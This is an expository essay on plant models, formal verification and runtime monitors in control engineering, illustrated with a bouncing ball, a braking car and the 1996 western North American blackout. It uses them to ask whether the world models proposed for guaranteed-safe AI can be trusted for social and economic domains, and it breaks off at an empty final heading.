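# Physical laws in plant models, and whether AI world models of people and economies can be trusted in the same way

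## Plant models, world models and what a safety proof assumes

In control engineering, the *plant* is the physical system being regulated, such as a car, an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a power grid. The *controller* is the device, now usually a computer program, that reads sensors and sends commands to the plant. A thermostat is a controller, and its plant is the boiler and the house it heats. A *specification* states what the controller and plant together must do or must never do. For example, the bedroom must stay above 16 degrees, or the car must never touch the one in front.

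Engineers can prove mathematically that some controllers meet their specifications. In 2024 a group of researchers proposed asking for similar proofs about advanced AI systems, which act on their users and on economies as well as on machines. How much assurance such a proof gives depends on the *plant model*, which is the mathematical description of the plant, and on the reasons for believing that model.

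### A proof about a model

Engineers often call a differential equation "the system", so when they show that the system is stable, they have strictly shown that the equation is stable. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses the name "Kopetz principle", after the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, for the idea that any definitive statement about a system's safety, stability or reliability is a statement about a model of it.

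Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a bouncing ball with height x and upward velocity v. In the air, x' = v and v' = −g, so the height changes at the rate v while gravity lowers v at the constant rate g. When the ball hits the ground, its velocity changes from v to −cv, where c is the fraction of its speed that the ball keeps after the bounce. The specification is that a ball released at height H always stays between the ground and H.

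That claim is false without further conditions, because a ball thrown upwards from H goes higher than H. Platzer therefore assumes that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downwards and that c equals 1, which means the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The proof uses one equation, 2gx = 2gH − v². It holds at the start, when x is H and v is zero. While the ball flies, both sides change at the same rate, 2gv, so they stay equal. A bounce reverses v but leaves v² unchanged. Because v² is never negative, x can never exceed H. Multiplying the equation by half the ball's mass gives the law of conservation of energy, under which the ball's potential and kinetic energy always add up to the energy it had at the start.

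The proof is correct, but real balls, unlike the one in the model, lose energy at every bounce. The error is harmless here because a ball that loses energy still stays below H, although the proof doesn't show that. Platzer notes that renaming the bouncing-ball file to "car" and proving it again in KeYmaera X, the program that checks such proofs, would not make any car safer. Someone still has to show that the model covers what the real system does.

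Engineers use *verification* for proving that the controller meets its specification within the model, and *validation* for comparing the model's predictions with measurements of the real system, for a stated use. This engineering sense of "validation", used here, is narrower than the one in *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities, which uses the word for the question of whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users and society. Logic cannot validate a model in the engineering sense. According to *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), only measurements can show whether a model faithfully represents the effects of actuators and environment. Muzy (2026), in *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems*, complains that engineers using formal methods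 fix their assumptions when they write the specification, and that these methods do not establish when the guarantee carries over to a physical machine, with its delays and imprecise motors.

One partial remedy is a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether observations still fit the model. The robot in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) can stop when they do not. For the bouncing ball, Platzer derives such a monitor from the proof, and a real ball triggers it. A monitor can block a bad command before it reaches the motor, but it can detect a wrong plant model only after the plant has begun to deviate from the model, and a safe fallback must still be available at that moment.

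### The three parts of guaranteed-safe AI

The proposal comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They object that developers judge AI systems mainly by testing them, and testers can miss a failure that users then find within a day. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. With better theory, they write, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

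By their definition, a guaranteed-safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce together. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement, in the world model's terms, of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check.

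An appendix gives the formal version. A policy π is a rule that chooses actions based on past observations. The world model m takes a world state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes, because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, which one could read as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

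ψ(π, m) depends only on π and m, so the calculation can be correct even if m doesn't describe the real system, for example if a file named "car" contains a model of a bouncing ball. To guard against this, Dalrymple and colleagues say the model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification, and where feasible should err on the side of including too many possible effects. They also recommend that developers monitor the model during operation and keep a backup system ready.

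How hard that condition is to meet depends on the specification, because the model only has to include what affects whether the specification is met. If the specification for a car mentions only collisions, the model has to include positions, speeds and road surfaces, but not the passengers' conversation. If the specification is that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the model has to include who reads the advice, what they do with it and how others respond, since all of these affect whether it harms someone.

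### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The examples below illustrate each level.

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data. A company tests a chatbot, fixes the bad answers it finds, and releases it.
- Level 1: the model is a trained black-box simulator. A neural network that has learned from dashcam video generates the next ten seconds of road for a given turn of the wheel. Engineers can run it but cannot read it.
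- Level 2: a machine-learning system generates many candidate causal models with probabilities attached, and people test it against models they already have. Asked how a drug lowers blood pressure, it should give the textbook mechanism a decent share of the probability.
- Level 3: human experts audit the causal models in full. Pharmacologists read every equation of the blood-pressure model, from dose to blood vessel, and sign it off.
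- Level 4: a formal proof shows that the model is a *sound abstraction* of fundamental physical laws. A simple model of a lift gives upper and lower limits for the cabin's position, and a proof from the physics of steel and motors shows that the cabin cannot leave them.
- Level 5: there is no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. A program must output a valid proof of a theorem, and whether the proof is valid does not depend on anything outside it.

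Level 4 is the one that rests on physical law. "Sound abstraction" means that the simple model allows everything the detailed model allows, and possibly more. For example, a railway model might record only that a train is between kilometre 12 and kilometre 13 and travelling at 100 to 120 km/h. If the train stays within that range of speeds, a minute later it is between kilometre 13.7 and kilometre 15. A simple model that gives a range of 13 to 15 is sound, but one that gives 14 to 15 is not, because a slow train that started at kilometre 12 falls outside that range. If the simple model is sound, a proof that the train never reaches a danger point also holds for the detailed model. But a very coarse model allows accidents that could not happen, and then the proof fails for a system that is safe.

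Soundness is a relation between two models, so trusting the simpler one requires trusting the more detailed one, and trust in the most detailed model has to rest on measurement. For fundamental physics, measurement is a good basis for trust. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are accurate for the conditions in which AI systems operate, and they would write into the specification that the system must not push the world out of those conditions. They also concede that a perfect account of physical dynamics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that people have to find out by observation.

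Level 4 does not describe ordinary engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues call it very ambitious and expect it to need immense computing power. They also suggest that models engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, would reach Level 4 or 5. That looks generous given how they define the levels. An engineer who writes x' = v, v' = −g uses a physical law, but seldom has a formal proof connecting the equation to the behaviour of atoms. A plant model usually rests on a law, some measured parameters and a long record of tests, which is closer to an excellent Level 3.

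### What a physical law contributes

The equations for a falling body predict that a one-kilogram steel weight dropped from five metres will hit the ground at 9.9 metres per second. Now suppose that for twenty years the price of butter has risen by about one per cent whenever the price of cheese rose by one per cent, and that a government uses this pattern to predict the price of butter if it caps the price of cheese. Both predictions rely on a regularity that people have observed many times, but only the first can support a proof.

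The weight hits the ground at the same speed whether a rope snapped, a worker opened the hook or a computer decided to let go. The relation is *invariant under intervention*, which means that it still holds after someone acts on the system. The correlation between cheese and butter prices may not be, because it may come from a shared cause, the price of milk. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how causal models represent an intervention: when someone sets one variable by hand, its causes stay as they were and only its effects change. On a model where milk drives both prices, capping the price of cheese doesn't change the price of milk, so the price of butter stays the same. But dairies that earn less on cheese might instead turn more of their milk into butter, and its price would fall. Twenty years of data in which the two prices rose together cannot show which of these would happen. Every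 command from a controller is an intervention, and so is every output of an AI system that somebody acts on, so a proof about either needs relations that are invariant under intervention.

The law also has a *validity range*, the conditions under which people have shown that the model is accurate enough for its use. Air slows the steel weight by well under one per cent over five metres, but it slows a feather so much that the equations are useless. An engineer can measure where between these two cases the equations stop being accurate enough. For butter and cheese, nobody knows the limits of the validity range until prices have passed them.

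Economic models are also harder to test than physical laws. A laboratory can drop a weight a thousand times in a week, from different heights, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the experiment. Governments rarely cap the price of cheese, and economic conditions differ each time they do. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, explains why repetition alone would not be enough. If a machine multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin, it can pass 120 tests and still get the next answer wrong. Tests justify trust in untested cases when they support a simple theory that covers those cases too. Newton's laws are such a theory, while a table of past prices is much more like the lookup machine. A good causal theory of the dairy trade would be somewhere in between.

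Plant models can still be wrong. A conservation law constrains the ball's motion but doesn't determine how bouncy the rubber is, so someone has to measure c. Lee points out that adding more physics does not always help, because the deformation and sound waves in a collision involve so many uncertain parameters that a cruder model may predict just as well. So engineers leave margins and prove that a controller stays stable for a range of parameter values. They also sometimes use a model outside its validity range without noticing. Wind-tunnel programmes for airliners collect little data far beyond the stall, the point at which the wing loses lift, so simulator designers extrapolate. Loss-of-control accidents have taken aircraft into those conditions.

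Engineers also have an advantage because, according to Lee, they often start with a model and then build something to match it. Chip makers do this so well that circuits follow their logical design billions of times a second for years. Nobody can manufacture a population to match a model, although people do write rules for markets and institutions, which participants sometimes follow.

### People, institutions and economies

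Many specifications that matter for AI cannot be written in terms of physics alone. Worden argues that AI systems have unforeseen effects on the social world as much as on the physical one, so a world model meant to block harmful outputs must also predict how people will think and respond. He offers no experimental evidence, but the examples in the guaranteed-safe proposal also suggest this, since they include household robots and medical diagnosis as well as vehicles and data centres. In that proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers can write accurate enough models of human users or the world economy by hand. They suggest learning such models from data or allowing for every behaviour a person might choose. They would also let one system combine strong models of its machinery with weaker models of its social surroundings.

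The cases that follow, from a braking car to simulated human beings, bear on two questions. Do models of people, institutions and economies have a basis comparable to that of a plant model, with relations that hold when someone intervenes, limits known in advance, and tests that are practical to repeat? If not, must guarantees be limited to *physics-dominated domains*, where physical laws and measured parameters determine every quantity in the specification within known bounds? If they must, proofs about brakes, reactors and locks would still be possible, but a proof that a chatbot's advice does no harm would not.

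## How a braking car is modelled and proved safe

A car approaching a stop sign is a good first case because only one object moves, and it moves along a line. The specification is that the car never passes the sign. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) develops the proof step by step, as a tutorial for the predecessor of KeYmaera X. If the sign were replaced by a car with a human driver, the model would also need assumptions about that driver.

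### The distance a car needs

Let x be the car's position and v its speed. While the car brakes with a constant deceleration b, x' = v and v' = −b. These are the equations of the ball in flight, with the brakes in place of gravity. If the car starts braking at speed v, its speed after t seconds is v − bt, so it stops after v/b seconds and travels v²/(2b). From 30 m/s (108 km/h), with b = 6 m/s², it stops in 5 seconds and travels 75 metres.

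A controller that brakes when the sign is exactly 75 metres ahead would need the car's position and speed at every instant, and Quesel and colleagues consider such a controller difficult or impossible to build. Real controllers read their sensors at intervals. Let ε be the longest time between two readings and A the strongest acceleration the engine can produce. Before the controller lets the car accelerate, it has to check that the car could accelerate at A for time ε and still stop in time.

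In ε seconds of full acceleration the car covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε. Braking from that speed takes another (v + Aε)²/(2b). Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the condition for the distance D that is left:

D ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

If A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, a car travelling at 30 m/s covers 3.01 metres during the interval and reaches 30.2 m/s, from which it needs 76 metres to stop. The condition requires about 79 metres, four more than the braking distance from 30 m/s. This extra distance grows with speed, to eight metres at 60 m/s, which is why Quesel and colleagues warn against adding a fixed margin.

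The controller may choose any acceleration between −b and A if the condition holds, and must brake otherwise. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller chooses within these limits, so the same proof covers a cautious controller and a sporty one, and would also cover a program that has learned to drive by trial and error. Platzer describes this as a verified sandbox around reinforcement learning.

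### The invariant

An *invariant* is a statement that is true at the start and that every step of the system keeps true. If it also implies the specification, then the specification holds after any number of steps, so there is no need to simulate them.

The proof uses the invariant x + v²/(2b) ≤ S, where S is the position of the sign. It means that the car can still stop in time. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, the invariant implies the specification, x ≤ S. The specification is not itself an invariant, because a car one metre before the sign and travelling at 30 m/s satisfies it but will have passed the sign a moment later.

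It remains to check that each thing the car can do keeps the invariant true:

- While the car brakes, x grows at the rate v and v²/(2b) shrinks at the same rate, so their sum stays constant.
- While the car stands still, nothing changes.
- While the car accelerates, the sum grows, and it grows fastest at full acceleration. The condition on D guarantees that it has not passed S after ε seconds, so it cannot have passed S earlier in the interval either.

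As with the bouncing ball, the invariant can be read in terms of energy. Multiplying both sides by the car's mass and by b gives the condition that the car's kinetic energy never exceeds the energy the brakes can remove over the remaining distance.

The prover can also help find the condition. When Quesel and colleagues left it out, the proof failed, and the formula left unproved was almost the missing condition. KeYmaera also produced a counterexample, a car travelling at 986 m/s, 23 metres before the sign. No car drives that fast, but the model did not rule it out.

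A successful proof also needs checking. Quesel and colleagues model a cruise control that must keep a car from exceeding a set speed, using plant equations that apply only up to that speed. The proof succeeds, but it also succeeds for a controller that always accelerates, because the car in the model cannot exceed the set speed. The fix is to let the car's motion continue above that speed. The proof then still succeeds for the original controller but fails for the one that always accelerates.

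### Where the 6 comes from

Now suppose it has rained and the road allows only b = 4, but the controller still uses b = 6. The car brakes at once when it is 79 metres from the sign, as hard as the road permits. Its speed at the sign is the square root of 30² − 2 × 4 × 79, which is about 16 m/s, or 59 km/h.

The proof remains valid, but it shows that the car stops in time if it can always decelerate at 6 m/s², and the car cannot brake that hard on the wet road.

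Newton's second law says that acceleration is force divided by mass, but the braking force has to be modelled separately. Quesel and colleagues mention a fuller braking model with separate terms for brake torque, static friction, rolling friction and air drag. They replace it with a single number because the last step of the proof can take doubly exponential time in the number of variables. In an emergency stop, the grip between tyre and road usually limits the braking force. To a first approximation, this grip is the car's weight times a friction coefficient, μ, so the mass cancels and the deceleration is b = μg. A deceleration of 6 m/s² then needs a μ of about 0.61, and 4 m/s² needs about 0.41. People measure μ by testing tyres on surfaces, and it changes with water, wear and temperature. The rule that grip is proportional to weight also summarises test results, and it is less exact than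 Newton's law.

One remedy is to prove the car safe for a range of braking strengths. Quesel and colleagues let the deceleration lie anywhere between a weakest value b and a strongest value B, and use b in the safety condition. They also add a factor for road conditions that reduces the braking further. With b = 4, the car needs about 117 metres and is safe on the wet road. On ice, where b may be about 1, the same formula gives roughly 460 metres. Using a single value for every road would therefore make the car slow down almost half a kilometre before each sign, even when the road is dry.

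The model also lets the deceleration start the instant the controller commands it. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked with a car brake on a test bench whose hydraulic unit responds only after 0.14 seconds. At 30 m/s a car travels 4.2 metres in that time, more than the whole allowance for ε. The mistake is easy to fix by counting the delay as part of ε, which raises the 79 metres to about 85, but one cannot learn of the delay from the equations alone.

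### Fitting a model to measurements

Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* defines system identification as building mathematical models of dynamic systems from their recorded inputs and outputs. These models differ in how much of them comes from theory.

In a first-principles model, the engineer derives the equations and takes the numbers from separate measurements, as with the stopping car when b comes from a tyre test. In a mixed or "grey-box" model, the engineer derives the equations but fits some of the numbers to recordings of the system itself. Lützow and colleagues modelled their brake this way. The braking torque is the product of the pressure, the piston area, the effective radius of the disc and the friction between pad and disc. They took the area and radius from the hardware and fitted six further parameters. In a purely data-fitted or "black-box" model, the engineer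 fits a flexible formula whose coefficients have no physical meaning. For the hydraulic unit of the same brake, they also trained a small neural network that predicts the next pressure from the last ten pressures and the last ten commands.

Fitting means choosing the parameters that make the prediction errors small. A formula with enough parameters can reproduce even the noise in a recording, so engineers often add a penalty for complexity. They then feed the model inputs that were not used in the fitting and compare its output with the measured output, as Ljung (2008) advises in *From Data to Models*. *Compare Measured and Model Output* (2005), a help page for an identification program, defines a score for this comparison, where 0 per cent means the model does no better than always predicting the average.

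Fresh data usually comes from the same kind of experiment as the old data, which limits what the test can reveal. Suppose an engineer records a slow process and finds a simple formula that fits both the original recordings and fresh ones. She then builds a controller that corrects the process many times a second, and the process starts to oscillate out of control. Neither set of recordings contained changes fast enough to show the small delays that now matter. The model was good enough to predict the slow process but not to control it quickly, so a model has to be validated for a stated use. Collecting the right data is even harder for large systems. Simulations of the western North American power grid showed it remaining stable under conditions in which it broke apart in 1996.

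A safety proof needs a limit on how far the real system can stray from the model. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, point out that a good average fit doesn't provide one. A real brake can differ a lot from its model. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recorded eight stops at different temperatures and with dry, wet and corroded discs, and fitted a model to each. One parameter, which governs how the pressure builds up, was 2.2 for one stop and 4.1 for another. A single model fitted to six of the stops together had a mean squared error for pressure more than seven times that of the worst individual model.

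An engineer can respond by checking the real machine against the model while the machine runs, or by broadening the model beforehand until it includes the machine's actual behaviour.

### Runtime monitors

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the check from the verified model by formal proof, so the check itself is known to be correct. For the car, it compares two successive sensor readings. If the earlier reading is a position x and a speed v, and the controller commanded the acceleration a, then after a time t of at most ε the model allows only a speed of v + at and a position of x + vt + at²/2. The check tests whether some t in this range gives the later reading, and whether the verified rule permits the controller's command. If both tests succeed at every step, the proof covers this run of the car, whatever software chose the commands.

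*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses three separate provers to extend the chain of proofs down to the program that runs on the machine, and tests the result on commodity robots. The remaining assumption is that the physical environment behaves as the model describes, which the monitors check during operation.

On the wet road, the monitor detects the mismatch with the model too late for the car to stop in time. The car is travelling at 30 m/s when the controller commands a deceleration of 6 m/s². After a tenth of a second, its speed should be 29.4 m/s according to the model, but it is 29.6 m/s. If the speed sensor can resolve 0.2 m/s, the monitor raises the alarm at once. (Real sensors are imprecise, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* addresses this problem.) The fallback is to brake, but the car is already braking as hard as the road allows,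 and it needed 112 metres to stop when it had only 79. The monitor could not have detected the problem before braking began, because driving at a steady speed does not reveal how well the car can brake.

Mitsch and Platzer say they can prove that the fallback starts early enough only if there is a known bound on how far the real system deviates from the model. Without that bound, the monitor still detects deviations when the sensors report, but the fallback limits the damage without guaranteeing safety. If the designer has proved the car safe for any deceleration between 4 and 8, the monitor accepts speeds from 29.2 to 29.6 after the first tenth of a second, and the car has kept its distance of 117 metres throughout. The monitor therefore works best when the designer has already chosen the range well.

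### Widening the model to fit the machine

*Reachset conformance* is used to choose the range. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed methods for it, and the test-bench study is a recent application. A model's *reachable set* at a given moment is the set of all outputs the model could produce at that moment. The model is reachset-conformant if this set always contains every output the real machine could produce. If a conformant model's reachable set stays clear of the unsafe region, the machine does too.

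To build such a model, an engineer starts from an ordinary one and adds uncertain terms, each of which can take any value within a range. An optimisation program then chooses the widths of these ranges to make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every measured curve. Lützow and colleagues did this with six of their eight stops, and the resulting model also enclosed the two they had held back.

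The definition speaks of every output the machine could produce, but the procedure only sees the ones somebody recorded. The gap between the two is a matter of probability. If an engineer fits p widths to n tests, then the expected probability that a new test lies entirely inside the sets is at least

1 − p/(n + 1)

With six widths and six tests, the formula gives a guarantee of only one seventh, or about 14 per cent. A 99 per cent guarantee would take 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues write that their eight stops demonstrate the method and that a guarantee useful in practice would need considerably more stops.

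The formula also assumes that the new test is *exchangeable* with the old ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mixture of conditions. All eight stops used the same pressure command, so the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who pumps the pedal. Even six hundred tests on clean discs wouldn't extend it to an oily disc.

A change to the machine also breaks the assumption. Lützow and colleagues doubled one setting of the pressure controller, as a software update might. The pressure then rose faster, and the measured curve left the old sets for part of the first half second. They repaired the model with a recursive method that Lützow and Althoff had published in 2025. It needs only the new recording and keeps an adjustable share of the old widths, here 99 per cent. Two of the widths grew, one from 1.30 to 1.71 and the other from 0.27 to 0.73, while the equations stayed the same.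 But one new recording gives almost no statistical assurance about the altered brake. Before any recordings exist, an engineer can only widen the sets by judgement, and Lützow and colleagues say this carries no statistical guarantee.

What a conformant model can prove also depends on the specification. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff give the example of a pendulum at rest that a disturbance shifts left or right, where it stays for the next reading. The reachable set contains both positions at both readings, so it also allows the pendulum to go from left to right, which it cannot do. This is harmless for a stop sign, because the specification only concerns where the car is at each moment. A specification about sequences, such as "whenever the pressure drops, it recovers within a second", needs *trace conformance*, which requires the model to reproduce each measured curve as a whole. *Simulation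 conformance* is stricter still, because the model must also match the machine's internal state, which must be measured.

A monitor can certify, without any probability attached, that a run has fitted the model so far, but not that it will continue to fit. A conformant model gives a prediction before anyone drives, and that prediction holds with a probability that depends on the tests. Neither approach helps with conditions that nobody anticipated. The test-bench model also covers only the friction between pad and disc, so the friction between tyre and road, which caused the crash at the wet stop sign, would need its own tests.

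### Whether laws are what earns the trust

So far this account has credited physical law with a lot. There are two good reasons to doubt that it deserves the credit.

Many refineries and chemical plants run on models that contain no physical law. In a *step test*, an engineer opens a steam valve by a few per cent, records how the temperature in a column changes over the next hours, and fits three numbers to the curve: how far the temperature eventually moves, how quickly it gets there, and how long it takes to start moving. Controllers built on such models have worked for decades, and the people who run the plants trust them.

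A step test is an intervention. The engineer does to the plant what the controller will do later, so the fitted numbers describe the plant's response to a command. Numbers fitted to twenty years of butter and cheese prices don't describe such a response, because nobody had set those prices by hand. A step test is also easy to repeat, so engineers run it again when the raw material changes, and feedback compensates for numbers that are somewhat wrong.

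But the fitted numbers hold only near the conditions of the test. Mitsch and Platzer use a water tank whose level changes at the inflow rate minus the outflow rate. That equation is conservation of mass, and it applies whether the tank is nearly empty or about to overflow. A step test on a half-full tank could produce a model that fits the test very well but leaves out the level at which the tank overflows. This is one reason plants don't rely on the fitted model for safety. They have relief valves and shutdown systems, which engineers design for emergencies using physical calculations.

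The brake bench allows a rough comparison on a single machine. The neural network for the hydraulic unit could be made conformant like any other model, but its reachable sets were wider than those of the model with physical structure. Lützow and colleagues attribute this to the network's additional approximation error. So trust within the tested range requires a relation that still holds under intervention, and enough tests to show that it does. It doesn't require a law, though a law makes the bounds tighter and lets an engineer extend them to untested conditions. If this is right, the lack of Newtonian laws in economics doesn't by itself rule out a trustworthy model of an economy. Trust would depend on whether anyone can run step tests on an economy, and whether the results would still hold a year later.

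The second doubt comes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argued in *The Dappled World* (1999) that laws of physics give reliable predictions only inside what she calls *nomological machines*. These are stable arrangements of parts, shielded from outside disturbance, that behave regularly when they run repeatedly. The solar system is a natural example, but most are built. Her best-known counterexample, taken from Otto Neurath, is a banknote swept by the wind across a square in Vienna. Mechanics provides no usable model of where it will land. On this view, a brake on a test bench is a nomological machine but a wet public road is not, so physics would have much less of an advantage over economics once the car leaves the workshop.

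The usual reply is that Newton's laws still apply to the banknote, and that nobody can predict its path because nobody knows the wind in enough detail. Cartwright would answer that this is a belief people have extended from the shielded cases to all the others. I don't think an engineer has to settle this.

A safety proof needs bounds, which are easier to get than predictions. Given the wind's top speed and a margin for gliding, one can draw a circle that will still contain the banknote ten seconds later, even though no one can predict its path within the circle. Quesel and colleagues bound the road's effect on braking in the same way. Their last braking model lets the deceleration vary, and the proof covers every motion in which the brakes achieve at least a stated fraction of their nominal strength.

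Cartwright's argument still applies to that fraction, which comes from measurements on particular roads with particular tyres, not from mechanics. Outside those conditions the bound is a guess, so shielding is needed again, this time as a restriction on where the car may drive. A carmaker can enforce part of that restriction, for example by switching off the automatic function when the temperature nears freezing.

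## The 1996 blackout in western North America that simulations called stable

A power grid has to keep running on the hottest afternoon of the year, even with several lines out of service. Its operators therefore use simulations to decide in advance how much power the lines may carry. On 10 August 1996, those simulations were badly wrong about the grid of western North America. Power grids are a useful case because their models combine some of the best-tested laws in physics with a rough guess about what millions of customers have switched on. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI have also suggested grid balancing as an application.

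### What a grid model contains

A large generator is a heavy rotor. Steam or falling water drives it with a power Pm, and the grid's demand for electricity brakes it with a power Pe. Newton's second law for rotation then gives the *swing equation*:

M δ'' = Pm − Pe

Here M measures the rotor's inertia, and δ is the rotor's angle relative to the rest of the grid. If the turbine supplies more power than the grid takes, the rotor speeds up and δ grows.

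The laws of electric circuits determine Pe. For a generator that feeds a distant region over a long line,

Pe = (EV/X) sin δ

where E and V are the voltages at the two ends and X is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current, which grows with length. A rotor that gets ahead sends out more power, and this brakes it. The line therefore works like a spring, and a disturbed rotor swings back and forth around its resting angle. Beyond 90 degrees a larger angle gives less power, so the rotor speeds up further and falls out of step with the grid.

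The stiffness of this spring is K = (EV/X) cos δ, and for small swings the frequency is √(K/M)/2π. Longer paths, lower voltages and larger angles weaken the spring and slow the swings. In the western grid, groups of generators swing against other groups hundreds of kilometres away, about once every four seconds.

Whether the swings die out depends on *damping*, which these two equations leave out. Damping comes largely from the generators' controllers and from the *load*, meaning everything that draws power. Engineers express it as a percentage. At 8 per cent, each swing is about 60 per cent as large as the one before. At zero the swings continue unchanged, and below zero they grow.

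So the grid's stability depends on the least certain parts of the model. Engineers can measure a rotor's inertia or calculate a line's reactance. Controllers follow rules that people wrote, but planners know those rules only if the plant's owner reports the right settings. Nobody can list every refrigerator and irrigation pump, so planners estimate the load with a formula that uses a few numbers to represent a whole district. Under a *constant current* formula, demand falls in proportion to voltage, which relieves a weakened grid. Under a *constant power* formula, customers draw more current as the voltage falls, which lowers the voltage further.

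### Seventy-five seconds in August

Saturday, 10 August 1996, was hot, and the Northwest was sending large amounts of power south to California, much of it from Canada. Two major lines were already out of service. At 15:42:37 a third, carrying 1,300 megawatts, sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power moved to other lines and loaded some of the smaller ones to 115 per cent of their rating. Five minutes later a faulty relay disconnected one of these, and another sagged into a tree. At 15:47:37 faulty protection circuits began to disconnect the thirteen generators of the McNary power station on the lower Columbia River, one after another.

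Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, used recordings to show that power then swung between north and south for about half a minute, with the swings neither growing nor shrinking, while a central program raised output at other dams to replace McNary's. Most of the extra power came from the upper Columbia, farther from California, so it added to the strain on the remaining lines, and voltages fell further.

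Then the power on a direct-current link from Oregon to Los Angeles, which its controls normally held constant, began to swing as well. As the voltage sank, the link's older converters lost control of the current at the bottom of each swing and regained it at the top, which made the swings grow faster. At 15:48:52, 75 seconds after the first McNary generator disconnected, the lines between Oregon and California disconnected. The grid broke into four islands, affecting 7.49 million customers.

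The swings slowed from 0.266 to 0.217 cycles per second during those 75 seconds. In the spring formula, that drop corresponds to losing about a third of the stiffness.

### The simulation and its five corrections

Kosterev and his co-authors worked for the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's transmission network. They first simulated the sequence of events with the standard planning data of the Western Systems Coordinating Council (WSCC), the utilities' regional reliability body. In the simulation, the swings died away, the voltage didn't decay, the direct-current link carried constant power, and the frequency dipped only 60 per cent as far as it had in reality.

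In a comment printed after the paper by Kosterev and colleagues, Morison, Yirga and Kundur of the consultancy Powertech Labs put the damping of the standard model at 8.1 per cent. John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory added measurements showing that the real grid's damping was 8.4 per cent that morning, 3.7 per cent after a line failure shortly before 15:00, and 3.5 per cent after the 15:42 failure. The standard model therefore roughly matched the damping of the healthy grid but did not reproduce how far it fell as equipment failed.

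Kosterev and colleagues then made five changes:

- They replaced a simplified model of the direct-current link with a detailed one that included its two types of converter and their limits.
- They added the central program that raised output at the dams. Planners usually left it out of such simulations.
- They removed the automatic response of large steam turbines to falling frequency. In practice, some boilers take minutes to respond. With this change, the simulated frequency dip matched the recording very closely.
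- They added the voltage controls of plants on the lower Columbia, including those of one plant where an operator had intervened by hand.
- They replaced the constant-current load in the Northwest and Canada with a mixture that included electric motors, since air conditioners and irrigation pumps made up much of the demand that day.

After the first four changes the simulated grid still had more damping than the real one, and only the new load brought the two together. The corrected model then gave these values for the voltage swings:

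| Stage | Recorded | Corrected simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, damping 0% | 0.247 Hz, damping 0% |
| After the dams raised output | 0.242 Hz, damping −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, damping −2.62% |
| Just before the breakup | 0.217 Hz, damping −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, damping −6.35% |

At −7.62 per cent, each swing is about 1.6 times as large as the one before.

All five errors concerned controllers, operating practice or customers, and correcting them left the swing equation and the circuit laws unchanged. Hauer pointed out that a WSCC working group had reported nearly all of the errors some years earlier. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the council had approved the group's recommendations but not carried them out.

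### Two models that fit one blackout

The match in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because other models can produce growing swings too. The Powertech engineers produced them without any motors in the model. They changed the load formula, mainly towards constant power, and added the central program, which took the damping from 8.1 to −3.2 per cent. They thought the grid had too little damping for that pattern of power flows, and that the direct-current link and the central program had only made the problem worse.

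The choice of model affected which remedy worked. In the Powertech simulations, adjusting the controllers at three power plants in southern California prevented the blackout. In the Bonneville simulations, extra capacitors along the north–south route prevented it, because they shortened the electrical distance and supported the voltage.

Kosterev and colleagues objected that the Powertech team had chosen a load formula that produced the swings, without regard to what customers were using. The team had also raised one setting of the direct-current link from 5 to 9 degrees to approximate its behaviour, a change with no physical basis. Kosterev and colleagues warned that a model fitted to one set of conditions may fail under others. The objection is a good one, because engineers can check the converters and steam plants without relying on the blackout recording. But it also applies to Kosterev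 and colleagues' own load model, because they inferred the share of motors from the weather and the season, and nobody had measured it.

The conditions were also unusual. Programmes to protect migrating fish had limited the number of generators running on the lower Columbia, and high water had made power from farther north plentiful. Apart from a smaller breakup that July, engineers had last seen such undamped swings in 1976, another year with excellent conditions for hydropower. The years in between were therefore little evidence of how well the model would predict the grid's behaviour in a year like 1996.

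### Testing the model on a schedule

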